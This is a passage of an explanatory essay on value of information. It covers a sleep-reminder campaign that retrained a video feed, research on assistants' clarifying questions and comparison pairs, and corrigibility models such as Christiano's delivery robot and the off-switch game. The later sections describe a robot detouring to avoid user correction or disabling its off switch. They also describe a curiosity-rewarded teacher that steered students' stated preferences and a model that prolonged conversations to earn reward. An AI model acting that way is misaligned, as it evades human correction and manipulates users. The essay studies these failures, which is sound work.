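| Time on the app from 1 to 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +92.85% |
| All time on the app | +2.18% | +13.51% |
| Time watching videos | +2.71% | +16.77% |
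| Time watching live streams | no significant change | no significant change |

The boost gave a reminder to only about one in six treated users. If it affected nobody else, its effect on those who got one is about six times the group average, as in the last column. For someone who spends 1.8 hours a day on the app, 13.51% is nearly 15 minutes.

After the campaign, the treatment group's total time on the app stayed 0.8% to 1.0% above the control group's for six weeks, though in some of those weeks the difference was only borderline significant. The evidence is much stronger for late-night use, which was 6.9% higher in the first week after the campaign and still 3.6% higher in the eighth.

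The reminders may have worked as intended on a few people. Among users who hadn't opened the app at night in the week before the campaign, the treatment group spent about 2% less time on it at night than the control group, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

### How a reminder could retrain the feed

The researchers call their explanation "forced exploration". It has five steps:

1. The feed underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos and similar content, so it rarely showed them any.
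2. It therefore got too few responses to correct the estimate, like the shop that stopped featuring product 3.
3. The boost put a celebrity video in these users' feeds, and their responses showed more interest than the system had predicted.
4. The next update used these responses to change what the feed showed, even though the boost had ended.
5. The new feed suited the users better, so they watched more, including late at night.

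The researchers add an "inaction zone" to explain why ordinary viewing hadn't already corrected the feed. In their model, $m_0$ is the share of celebrity content that the system thinks suits a group of users best, and also the share it shows them. The share that would really suit them best is $\theta$. With a typical set of new responses, the system's estimate becomes

$$m = (1-\omega)\,m_0 + \omega\,\theta,$$

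where $\omega$ is the weight of the new data compared with what the system already believed. Changing the feed has a cost $K$, which can stand for retraining, engineering work or internal approval. In the simplest version of the model, the expected gain in viewing from a change is $(m-m_0)^2$, so the platform changes the feed only if

$$|m - m_0| > \sqrt{K}.$$

Smaller shifts in the estimate fall in the inaction zone, and the feed stays as it is.

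Suppose a group would be happiest with 10% celebrity content, the feed shows 2%, and the platform changes the feed only if its estimate moves by more than 2 percentage points. If data from ordinary viewing have a weight of 0.1, the estimate rises to 2.8% and the feed stays the same. If the campaign's data have a weight of 0.5, the estimate rises to 6% and the feed triples its celebrity content.

Similarly, one response from the user with a 20% chance of being keen on message B couldn't change the system's next choice. The obstacle in that case was the system's low prior, whereas here it is the penalty for making a change.

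Nobody has observed the inaction zone, and the researchers describe their rule as a simplification. The rule also fits poorly with the platform's regular batch updates to its models, which don't obviously involve a separate decision about whether each change is worthwhile. But the rest of the explanation doesn't depend on the zone, because a feed that rarely shows celebrity videos will learn slowly who likes them even if updating has no downside.

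### Did the feed change?

The feed's mix of videos shifted towards entertainment and remained different after the boost ended. The mix should have stayed much the same if the reminders had simply persuaded people to stay up, or entertained them because they were new.

| Category | Share of recommended videos in the control group | Relative change, campaign week | Relative change, next eight weeks |
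|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.85% | +3.89% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +1.46% | +0.58% |
| Sports | 1.83% | +1.20% | +1.34% |
| Current affairs and news | 0.61% | −1.83% | −1.29% |
| Books | 1.26% | −2.42% | −2.41% |

Categories that had been more common in celebrity fans' feeds before the experiment tended to gain more share (p < 0.001). This is the best evidence for the researchers' explanation, because a system that had just learned someone liked celebrities would be expected to recommend what other celebrity fans watch.

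However, the changes are tiny. The share of celebrity videos rose from 2.03% to about 2.06% in the campaign week. The significance tests also treat each user's days as independent, although people tend to watch similar things from one day to the next, so the results for single categories are less certain than they look. The changes could also have another cause, because the feed ranks videos partly by time of day. If people stayed up later for any reason, their daily mix would include more of whatever the feed shows at night, even if the feed had learned nothing new about them.

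The researchers also considered whether the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrities. If so, people should have become more likely to watch the celebrity videos in their feed, and perhaps similar videos. The researchers therefore looked at conversion rates, the share of recommended videos that people watched. These rose in almost all of the 38 categories, and the rise had no significant link to how closely a category was related to celebrity content (p = 0.23). They infer that the feed had become better at choosing videos within each category.

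That result is evidence against the reminders working as an advertisement for celebrities in particular, but they could still have made people feel warmer towards the whole platform. The researchers can't rule this out. They think it's unlikely to be the main cause, partly because live-stream viewing, which the boosted ranking doesn't control, didn't change.

The researchers also predicted that the feed would learn most about users who had been getting a moderate amount of celebrity content. It would already have learned the tastes of heavy viewers, and it would have good evidence that the lightest viewers weren't interested. Across five equal groups of users, ordered from the most celebrity content to the least, the relative changes in celebrity content's share of the feed were −0.05%, +1.13%, +1.71%, +0.62% and +0.62%. These changes appear to follow the predicted pattern, but none of the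 differences between the groups is statistically significant. The prediction is also debatable, since a feed that has shown someone almost no celebrity videos may have the most to learn about that person's interest in them.

The persistence of the effect makes novelty an unlikely explanation, because few people would still be reacting to a 30-second clip two months later. Persistence is weaker evidence against habit, since someone who stays up late for a week may keep doing so. The late-night effect also roughly halved between the first week and the eighth, as it might if a habit were fading. The researchers argue that habit would repeat people's existing viewing patterns and wouldn't reshape their feeds across so many categories. That argument depends on the evidence that the feeds changed for reasons other than the time of day.

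### Spillovers and missing links

Several checks support the conclusion that the boost caused the extra viewing. The two groups were alike before the campaign. Users who never opened the app at night during the campaign, and so couldn't get the boost, watched the same amount in both groups. On the first day, the campaign also had no detectable effect on the first video in each session, where reminders almost never appeared.

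The two groups also shared a recommender, which is a harder problem because what it learned from treated users could have changed the control group's feeds. The researchers argue that this spillover was small because only 10% of users were treated, the boost changed very little of what those users saw, and each user's recommendations depend mainly on their own history. They add that any spillover would probably have made the groups more alike, so the true effect may be larger than the measured one. These arguments are reasonable, but the experiment didn't test them. Google's co-diverted design would have limited such spillover.

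The size of the effect is the hardest thing to explain. The researchers put the boosted reminder at about 0.25% of a treated user's recommendations for a single day, or one video in 400. Over the eight-day campaign, a user got about 3,200 videos, so one extra reminder was about 0.03% of them. The response to that one clip would have had to improve the user's feed enough to nearly double their late-night use. The system could have learned more by pooling many users' responses, but that would probably have improved the control group's feeds too. The effect was also largest during the campaign week, so if learning caused it, most of that learning happened within a few days.

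The experiment shows that the campaign increased late-night use. The role of the recommender's learning is inferred, because the researchers couldn't directly observe how far the feed had misjudged each user. A stronger test would have excluded responses to the reminders from the training data for half of the treated users. The exploration test on Facebook Watch included a similar comparison.

### Data from a reminder, used to keep people watching

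The platform ran the campaign partly to test how a boost would affect viewing and the recommender, but nobody chose the reminders to find out who liked celebrities. When engineers reserve feed space for uncertain videos, they decide how much to explore and watch for harm. If the researchers are right, the reminders let the recommender learn who liked celebrities without anyone making those decisions.

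The reminders were apparently meant to get viewers to bed, but the responses went to a system that ranks videos by predicted viewing, likes and shares, and doesn't account for sleep. A viewer who watches a reminder to the end and keeps scrolling gives the system evidence that they like the celebrity. If they take the advice and close the app, the system could at most treat that as a reason to show fewer reminders.

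The study didn't measure sleep or well-being, so it can't show how many people were worse off, and some may have been glad to find videos they liked. But time on an app is a poor measure of what people want from it. Renjie Bao of Princeton University estimates that paying users of a US short-drama app watch 82.1% more than they intended (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems*, 2026). In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan show how even a platform that wants to benefit its users can fail to do so if it sees only their engagement. In their model, changes to a feed that increase engagement can make users either happier or less happy.

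Luo, Yao and Zhang suggest that platforms could deliberately use such interventions as "targeted exploration campaigns" to discover hidden preferences and correct errors in their models. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the campaign's original purpose. The platform would be using a health message to test what keeps users awake, including those who want to stop watching.

A platform could gain viewing time from such a campaign even if the reminders partly worked. Suppose ten people get a reminder. One goes to bed an hour earlier that night, and the other nine keep watching. The feed learns enough from those nine to keep each one watching for two extra minutes a night over the next eight weeks. The platform loses 60 minutes of viewing and gains 1,008. It could also truthfully report that one person in ten took the advice.

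Similar reminders are now used elsewhere. *剧中角色“喊你休息”，短剧上线防沉迷提醒视频* (张, 2026) reports that the Chinese short-drama app Hongguo has begun to show late-night viewers clips of 10 to 20 seconds in which familiar drama characters tell them to rest. One character tells viewers to leave the remaining excitement for later. The clips appear in the recommendation feed, so if the app trains on viewers' responses to them, the feed could learn from them in the same way. Hongguo also shows a line of text above the drama to people who have watched for a long time, which gives the system far less to learn about their taste.

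A platform that wants its reminders to help people sleep could exclude responses to them from its training data, but the feed would still learn from whatever people watched next, so the ranking may also have to change. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) describes TikTok's time-management tools as easy to dismiss, and calls for changes to the recommender and effective breaks, including at night. Bao's estimates also suggest that breaks and default limits would improve users' long-run welfare.

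Hongguo plans to let users choose when their sleep reminders appear. A bedtime a user sets is direct evidence of what they want, which viewing records don't provide. The feed could then stop recommending videos at that hour.

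## Chat assistants: questions to the user and paired answers

A chat assistant can ask people what they want instead of inferring everything from their behavior. A request to book a flight to London leaves out the budget, the departure time and whether a stopover is acceptable. The assistant can guess these details or ask about them. If it asks, the same person who spends time answering gets the better booking.

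Developers of assistants also learn from paired answers. Someone reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and the developer uses many such choices to train the model. Most of the benefit goes to people who use the model later.

### When a question is worth the user's time

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply to language models the rule that Boutilier and Zemel used for film ratings. The assistant asks its best question only if the expected value of the answer is greater than a charge $c$ for the user's time and effort. The model does the calculation itself, without further training:

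1. It lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. It considers a few questions with fixed answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, it estimates how likely each answer is and how its probabilities would change.
4. It compares the best action after each answer with the best action now, and subtracts $c$.
5. If the best question still has a positive value, it asks that question and starts again. Otherwise it acts.

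Suppose an assistant is 90% sure which of two options is right, and asking the user one question would settle it but carries a penalty of 0.2. If the right option is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, the answer raises the expected value by 0.1, so the assistant should act without asking. If the right option is worth 10, the answer raises the expected value by 1, so the assistant should ask. The common rule of asking until the model's confidence passes a threshold treats these cases alike, because confidence is 90% in both.

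The researchers tested the rule in four domains. In a guessing game, the model had to identify one of 100 animals, and a right guess was worth 1. In medical diagnosis, it had to choose among 15 conditions, and a right answer was worth 10. In the flight task, it was given a traveller's five earlier choices and had to predict which of three new flights the traveller would prefer. For the shopping task, the researchers removed details such as size and colour from the requests.

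When GPT-4.1 asked nothing, it identified 1% of the animals and 6% of the conditions. With the rule and a charge of 0.01, it identified 76% of the animals after an average of about 12 questions, and 78% of the conditions after about 8. The table shows GPT-4.1's scores after subtracting the charges. For each task and charge, it compares the rule with the best of four alternatives: asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to stop, or using a confidence threshold.

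| Task | Rule, charge 0.01 | Best alternative | Rule, charge 0.05 | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten animal games and one diagnosis | 14.14 | 14.40 | 9.07 | 8.30 |
| Flights | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Shopping | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The rule did about as well as the best alternative. This comparison favours the alternatives, since nobody would know in advance which of them to use. The rule still needs some tuning, because someone has to choose the charge.

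The rule did worse when the penalty for each question was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.10, it scored 1.38 on the guessing tasks, against 2.28 for a confidence threshold. With a penalty of 0.20 it scored −0.96, whereas asking nothing would have scored 0. A system with accurate estimates shouldn't do worse on average than one that asks nothing, because it asks only when it expects to gain more than the penalty. The model therefore probably overestimated the value of its questions. Dong and colleagues found that its stated probabilities were less reliable for diagnoses than for animals. Choosing the highest of several rough estimates also tends to favour a question whose value the model has overestimated.

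When the charge rose from 0.01 to 0.05, GPT-4.1's average number of questions per animal game fell only from 11.8 to 11.5, while Gemini's fell from 8.5 to 4.2.

The penalty is the same for the tenth question as for the first, although people may lose patience as the questions continue. The rule also counts only the benefit to the current task. If an assistant remembers answers from one conversation to the next, they can help with later tasks too, so more questions become worthwhile, but some of them will do little for what the user wants today.

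By contrast, Chopra and Shah (2025), in *Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations*, choose questions by information gain and set a maximum number of turns, but no other penalty for taking the user's time. The best question comes closest to halving the remaining possibilities. If these are flu, pneumonia, enteritis and asthma, the system might ask about difficulty breathing, which separates pneumonia and asthma from the other two. This question gets the highest score even if all four conditions call for the same treatment. The method does save computing, making about a tenth as many calls to the language model as an earlier method. It also reuses lines of questioning that worked for people with similar problems, so one person's answers can shorten another's conversation.

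### Training a model to ask

Language models rarely ask questions unless someone instructs or trains them to. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) removed information from 4,930 complete requests by users of a commercial assistant. For example, a request to summarise an article's economic implications in five bullet points became a request for help with the article. They then tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even among the vaguest requests, no model asked a question about more than 10.8%, though newer models may ask more.

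Telling a model to ask questions isn't enough, because it may also ask when a request is already complete. With an instruction that encouraged questions, Qwen3.5-27B asked them in response to 47.2% of the vaguest requests, up from 2.0%. But it also did so for 42.8% of complete requests, up from 1.6%, so many users would have answered unnecessary questions.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the model with a score for each question. They first used another language model to map out many possible conversations, in which a simulated user revealed a missing detail only if a question asked for it. A question's score is

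$$R = \alpha \min(n, n_{\max}) + Q.$$

Here $n$ is the number of missing details the question obtains, up to a limit of $n_{\max}$, and $\alpha$ is a weight. $Q$ is the average score of the conversations that could follow, where each score is how well the final answer covers what the user wanted, minus a penalty for each turn. A question that obtains nothing gets zero for the first term and an extra penalty. This method therefore does penalise questions that take the user's time without improving the outcome.

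The trained model asked questions in response to 91.2% of the vaguest requests but only 5.2% of complete ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, its answers' coverage of what users wanted rose from 0.38 to 0.67 for the vaguest requests and from 0.58 to 0.74 for complete ones. It still asked some fruitless questions, averaging only 0.87 details per question on the vaguest requests. The penalty counts turns rather than effort, so it is no larger for a question that asks for three things than for a question that asks for one, even if the user has to write a long reply.

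The value of a detail also depends on who defines it. The training gives credit for any detail in the original request, whether or not it would have changed the answer much. Zhang and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to collect personal information that a task doesn't need. They recommend limiting what a model may ask for, auditing sensitive questions and giving users a clear way to decline.

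*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) uses a different penalty. In one example, a user asks about an operating loss carryforward (a past loss that a company can set against later profits), and the model's table covers two years. When the model asks generally for more context, the user only restates the query, and the model gives the wrong figure. It answers correctly when it instead asks about the period and the user specifies the year.

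To reward the second kind of question, the researchers use a frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change. They compare the probability it gives to the correct answer $y^*$ with and without the user's reply $u$, where $h$ is the rest of the conversation:

$$IG = \log P(y^* \mid h, u) - \log P(y^* \mid h).$$

The model's reward includes 0.3 times this amount, within limits. A separate term adds 0.3 if the model asks about an ambiguous query, and subtracts 0.3 if it fails to ask about an ambiguous query or asks about a clear one. There is no penalty for a second or third question about an ambiguous query.

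In a test on 1,952 financial queries, the trained model asked the user a question for 87.3% of the ambiguous queries and 26.0% of the clear ones. Only 16% of the queries in the dataset are ambiguous. If the test set has the same proportion, about 60% of the queries that led the model to ask a question were clear. Accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, still rose from 0.581 before this stage of training to 0.795 after it.

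The reward for information may explain some of the needless questions. If a reply triples the frozen model's probability of the right answer, the model receives a reward of 0.33, slightly more than the penalty for asking about a clear query. Training rescales the two amounts separately, so they don't simply cancel out. Without the information reward, the model asked about only 16.7% of clear queries, but it also asked about fewer ambiguous ones, and accuracy fell to 0.744. On two sets of general-knowledge questions it hadn't trained on, the full version asked about 5.6% of one set and 9.4% of the other.

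### Rewards for curiosity

A model can also earn a reward for learning about the person rather than the request. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, use a separate classifier that reads the conversation and gives each possible type of user a probability. The reward for a turn is

$$r_t = R_t + \gamma\,\phi(b_{t+1}) - \phi(b_t), \qquad \phi(b) = b(u^*) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|}.$$

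Here $R_t$ is the ordinary reward for a good conversation, and $b_t$ and $b_{t+1}$ are the classifier's probabilities before the turn and after the user's reply. $u^*$ is the user's true type, which the researchers know because they assign it. $|\mathcal{U}|$ is the number of types, and $\gamma$ gives later rewards slightly less weight. The bonus is therefore the increase in the probability the classifier assigns to the true type.

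Suppose there are two types of student, and the classifier starts at 50% for each. If the teacher's first question raises the probability of the true type to 90%, the bonus is 0.4, ignoring $\gamma$. Ten more turns that leave it at 90% earn no bonus, so the method doesn't reward the teacher for continuing once the teacher knows the student's type, though it has no penalty for taking up the student's time.

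Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for $\phi$ itself after every turn. In the example, this would add another 0.4 to the reward for each of the ten extra turns. The model learned to prolong its conversations, and their quality declined.

A bonus for increases rewards the model for knowing more about the student at the end of a conversation, even if that knowledge hasn't improved the lesson. This is because the bonuses the researchers list add up to the final probability minus the initial one when the conversation ends. The researchers cite a theorem that such a bonus leaves the best strategy unchanged, but it relies on gains and losses cancelling out over an endless series of turns.

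The experiments used a teacher and simulated students, who preferred either stories or hands-on activities. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged pairs of conversations, one from a teacher with a bonus and one from a teacher without. The table shows how often the teacher with the bonus won.

| What the bonus rewards | Adapting to students who prefer stories | Adapting to students who prefer activities | Conversation quality |
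|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in the probability of the true type | 94.0% | 56.5% | 40.3% |
| Increase in the logarithm of that probability | 94.5% | 53.5% | 57.5% |
| Probability of the true type, every turn | 66.5% | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| Certainty about the type, right or wrong | 0.5% | 96.0% | 64.8% |

The last row shows what can go wrong if a system earns reward only for certainty. This teacher pushed every student towards hands-on activities. One student said they loved stories and games. The teacher replied that it preferred hands-on learning too and proposed an experiment, and the student then agreed that they learned best by doing things. The classifier could now assign the student a type with certainty, but the teacher had produced the evidence. Good's theorem assumes that observing something doesn't change it, and the teacher's questions broke that assumption.

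The problem would not have shown up in average results. Across both groups, this teacher won 48% of the comparisons on adapting to students, so it looked much like the teacher without a bonus. It won 65% of the comparisons on quality. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior". They blame it mainly on the ordinary reward, which did not depend on each student's preferences, and conclude that in such cases the bonus must depend on the student's true type.

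The paper also introduces exercise dialogues, in which an adviser has to find the best of eight recommendations, such as a team sport or yoga at home. Each simulated user has 20 attributes, but only five affect the recommendation. The others include political views and pets. The user "type" here is simply the best recommendation, so a question about politics would earn no bonus. It would earn one if the reward were for learning all 20 attributes. The paper reports no trained model for this task, only that an agent with a fixed script, which asks two to five questions, succeeded 88% of the time.

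Developers often don't know the right answer during training, so some methods reward certainty anyway. Bai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Be Sure*, a study from Amazon, do this for film recommendations. After each of the user's replies, the assistant generates five lists of five films. If the lists are nearly the same, their entropy is low and the assistant is fairly certain what to recommend. The reward for a turn is the fall in entropy:

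$$I = H(\text{before}) - H(\text{after}).$$

This measure can distinguish between questions that look similarly good. In one case, a language model judge scored two opening replies similarly for interactivity (0.9 and 0.8), but entropy fell by 1.73 bits after the first and 0.73 bits after the second.

The reward doesn't penalize taking up the user's time, but conversations didn't get longer. On one set of film conversations, the untrained model recommended the right film within five turns in 25.4% of cases, compared with 32.8% for the best version trained on entropy and 30.0% for a model trained to be interactive. When the entropy-trained model succeeded, it took 2.74 turns on average, compared with 2.94 for the untrained model.

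In principle, this assistant could learn to talk users into a narrower taste, as the controlling teacher did. The higher success rate suggests that it didn't, because the original conversation fixed which film was right. But a language model played the users, and real people might be easier to steer. Bai and colleagues list the lack of human judgements as a limitation.

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, reward a turn if the user's reply changes what the model does next. If the model takes action $a$, which is $L$ tokens (short pieces of text) long, after reply $o$, the reward is

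$$r = \frac{1}{L}\log\frac{\pi(a \mid h, o)}{\pi(a \mid h, \varnothing)}.$$

$\pi$ is the probability the model gives to its own action, and $\varnothing$ means a placeholder has replaced the reply. This measure is closer to the value of information than entropy is, because a reply that doesn't change the action scores zero. But it doesn't show whether the new action is better.

Training on this reward alone did not improve results. Across a range of tasks, the small model Qwen3-4B averaged 0.326 without training, 0.319 when it trained on information alone, and 0.481 when it trained on information and success together. The combined method gives information less weight when the model's attempts at a task have different results, since those results show which attempt was best. Without this adjustment, the model asked general, open-ended questions much more often, and conversations and replies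 grew longer. The method doesn't directly penalize taking up the user's time, and it gives information the most weight when all attempts succeed equally, so training could reward questions that the task didn't need.

All five training methods used simulated users, who answer cooperatively and don't get bored. None of the papers describes a deployed product. The models in Zhang and colleagues' tests rarely asked questions, which suggests that the companies behind them hadn't trained them strongly to ask, but this is an inference from the models' behaviour.

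### Choosing two answers to compare

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the answer they prefer from each pair, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model rates highly. The two answers are usually random samples from the language model, and as a result many pairs provide little new information about people's preferences.

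Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study, choose the pairs deliberately. For each request, the language model writes sixteen answers, which can form 120 pairs. The reward model has 100 small additional networks, and each gives its own estimate of every answer's reward. If network $z$ gives answers $Y$ and $Y'$ the rewards $r_z(Y)$ and $r_z(Y')$, it predicts that a person will prefer $Y$ with probability

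$$p_z = \frac{e^{r_z(Y)}}{e^{r_z(Y)} + e^{r_z(Y')}}.$$

The system picks the pair for which $p_z$ varies most across the 100 networks. It therefore avoids pairs with an obvious winner and pairs for which every network predicts a chance near 50%. In the second case the choice is uncertain, but seeing it would do little to show which network is right.

One example request was to classify the sentiment of a comment about getting water from food. The system selected a pair in which one answer called the comment positive and the other called it neutral. In the least informative pair, both answers said "positive" in different words.

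The experiment used a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro made the choices in place of people. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the new method performed as well as ordinary training did with 200,000. The experiment measured performance by how often the reward model preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 1,000 new requests.

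Choosing better pairs accounts for only part of this gain. The ordinary method collects all its choices using the original model and trains afterwards, while the new one updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices. A version that updated this way but compared random pairs also did much better than the ordinary method.

The researchers project that their method would perform as well with a million choices as ordinary training would with a billion. The projection extends fitted curves well beyond the data, since the experiment had only 200,000 training requests. It also assumes that real people's choices would be as easy to learn from as the simulator's.

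### Who gains from a comparison

The rule chooses pairs only by how much the networks disagree, without accounting for the quality of the answers. Information-directed sampling, by contrast, balances the information gained from a choice against the loss from making it. All sixteen answers come from the current model, so they are unlikely to be absurd, but the pair may not include the best one.

Suppose there are three answers, and all the networks predict a reward of 4 for answer A. Half of them predict 3 for B and 0 for C, and the other half predict the reverse. The variance of the predicted choice is 0.20 for B and C, but only 0.02 for A paired with either, so the system shows B and C. If either half of the networks is right, the person will pick the better of the two about 95% of the time and get an expected reward of about 2.9. Showing only A would have given them a reward of 4 and less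 to read.

The comparison can also help the person making it. If A's reward were 2 instead of 4, the system would still show B and C, and the person would again get about 2.9. That would be better for them than getting A, as long as the gain was worth the extra reading. The system doesn't check whether the comparison helps the person.

When a user chooses between paired answers, most of the benefit goes to later users, because the developer uses each choice to train a model for everybody. The user who chose benefits only if they come back, and even then their choice is one of thousands. In this respect, a paired answer resembles a test view of a new video. A clarifying question, by contrast, can immediately benefit the person who answers it.

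The conflict hardly arises when the developer pays people to compare answers, because those people don't need the answers. It does arise when an assistant shows two answers to someone who came for help, as some chat products do. The DeepMind paper reports no such use of its method, and companies don't appear to have published how their products choose which pairs to show. Some may choose pairs for disagreement because they would then need much less data, but that is a guess.

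When an assistant asks which of two answers a user prefers, the user can at least see that the system is collecting information about their preferences. They can't tell, though, whether it left out an answer it rated more highly. A product could avoid leaving out that answer by always showing the one with the highest estimated reward and choosing only the other for the information it would provide. In the first example, this would reduce the variance from 0.20 to 0.02, so the system would give up most of the information to make sure the user sees A.

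## A robot that avoids or seeks correction

A chat assistant that weighs the value of an answer against the user's time may ask too many or too few questions, but it has no reason to avoid hearing from the user. Some designs do create such a reason, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives an example on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI safety.

A robot has to deliver a parcel. From what it has seen of the user, it is 60% sure the parcel should go to the user's home and 40% sure it should go to the office. Delivering to the right address is worth 1, and delivering to the wrong one is worth 0. One route to the user's home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch. If the user sees the robot heading for the wrong address, the user will object, and the robot will understand and change course.

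The robot finds the reward function that best explains the user's past behaviour, then acts to maximise it. At the moment, that function gives 1 for delivering to the house and 0 for delivering to the office. If the robot avoids the restaurant, it will deliver to the house and score 1. If it passes the restaurant, there is a 40% chance that the user will send it to the office, so it expects only 0.6 by its current function. It will therefore give up as much as 0.4 units of reward, for example by taking a long detour, to avoid being corrected.

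Now suppose the robot treats the user's wish as an unknown fact. If it avoids the restaurant, it has a 60% chance of being right, so its expected value is 0.6. If it meets the user, it will deliver to the right address either way, so its expected value is 1. The expected value of information from the meeting is the difference, 0.4 units, and the robot will give up as much as that to meet the user.

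Christiano's rule also covers a robot that maximises a weighted average of the possible reward functions. This robot scores home as 0.6 and the office as 0.4. Averaging makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it, because meeting the user is worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, which is still less than the 0.6 for home.

| How the robot scores the delivery | Avoiding the user | Meeting the user | What it will give up |
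|---|---|---|---|
| By its best guess now | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 to avoid the user |
| By the average of its guesses now | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.08 to avoid the user |
| By what the user really wants | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 to meet the user |

All three robots have the same beliefs and expect the same correction. The first two go wrong because they evaluate a future delivery using their current beliefs.

Making the robot ignore what the user says doesn't help. It would deliver to the house even if the user protested, and it would still take the detour if the user could switch it off. A robot that didn't foresee its own changes of mind would have no reason to hide from the user, but it wouldn't seek the user out either. Christiano notes that in other cases such a robot could go round in circles forever.

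Christiano describes two remedies. One is for the robot to learn what the user thinks of its methods as well as its results. If asked whether the robot should dodge them to escape correction, users would say no, and the robot could learn this the same way it learns about addresses. It would then be learning something closer to a set of instructions than to the user's values. The value of information still matters, because users consider it when they judge what the robot should do.

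The other remedy is to give the robot a fixed but indirect goal: maximise the user's utility as estimated from all its interactions, including future ones. The robot's beliefs then change, but its goal doesn't. If the estimate used only past interactions, the robot would be following its old rule again. Christiano finds this remedy more intuitive, but it is harder to apply when the robot can't compute the probabilities. The first remedy is less principled but easier to adapt to a robot with limited memory and computing power. He thinks both are workable and doesn't regard the problem as a serious obstacle.

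### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, had already set out a formal version of the second remedy. The agent considers every complete history $h$ of actions and observations that might follow an action $a$. It scores each history by the utility functions $U$ that would be probable if that history had happened, and chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h).$$

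The formula accounts for the value of information through $P(U \mid h)$. A history in which the user says "office" makes the office function certain, so delivering there scores 1. If the agent used its present probabilities for $U$ instead, the formula would give the 0.52 in the table.

The LessWrong forum post *value learners and wireheading* explains the idea with a drone that brings you a sandwich. The drone estimates that you are equally likely to be at home or at work, and it can find out for a small charge. If it judges the delivery by its present mixture of goals, both places are worth the same, so finding out has no benefit. It pays the charge only if it judges the delivery by the goal it will have once it knows where you are.

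The post also points out that no real agent can examine every possible future, and that shortcuts can bring the problem back. An agent that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead has an incentive to stop its later self from looking past that point, much as the first robot protects its present guess.

### A game between a person and a robot

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from what they do, usually treating the person as an expert who acts as if nobody were watching. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues replace this setup with a two-player game. The human knows a parameter $\theta$ that describes their preferences, and the robot has only a prior over it. In each round, both see the state $s$, act, and receive the same reward, $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$.

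Nothing in this reward mentions learning. It still gives the robot a reason to learn and the human a reason to teach, because both do better later if the robot knows $\theta$. The researchers prove that the robot's posterior, together with the current state, contains everything it needs to act optimally. One can therefore write the value of a situation as a function of the state and the robot's belief $b$:

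$$V(s,b) = \max E\big[R + \gamma V(s', b')\big],$$

where the players choose their rules of action jointly, $s'$ and $b'$ are the next state and belief, and $\gamma$ is the weight on later rewards. An action that improves the belief raises the second term, so it can be worth a lower reward now.

In one example, the person gives up reward to inform the robot. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta$ is 0.49, her best two items are both staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would infer that she clearly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, worth 1, the robot can infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. Her own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. In the best joint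 plan, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

The paper also reports a simulation in which a person steered a robot around a grid, repeated for 500 sets of preferences. The robot did better afterwards if the person had shown it several good places than if she had gone straight to the best one and stayed there. Users of a recommender may also choose things partly to train it, and a recommender that treats every choice as a plain statement of taste could misread them.

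### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), applies this to a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot is considering an action with utility $U$ to the human, and it doesn't know $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and let the human decide. A rational human allows the action only if $U$ is at least 0. The gain from deferring is therefore

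$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)] - \max\{E[U],\,0\}.$$

This is the expected value of information for a single decision, where the information is whether $U$ is positive. It can't be negative, for the same reason as in Good's theorem, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, recounts an example by Stuart Russell. A digital assistant can book Alice an expensive hotel, and it considers the booking's utility to her equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 10. If the assistant asks, there is a 60% chance that she will approve, in which case the booking will be worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected utility of 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, the assistant is already 90% sure that she will approve, and asking raises the expected utility only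 from 40 to 40.5.

The result depends on the link between what Alice wants and what she does. If the robot thought the switch worked at random, like a lightning strike, deferring would never be better than the best of its other options. People fall between these extremes, so the paper also considers a human who sometimes makes mistakes. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

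$$\Delta = \sigma^2 E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

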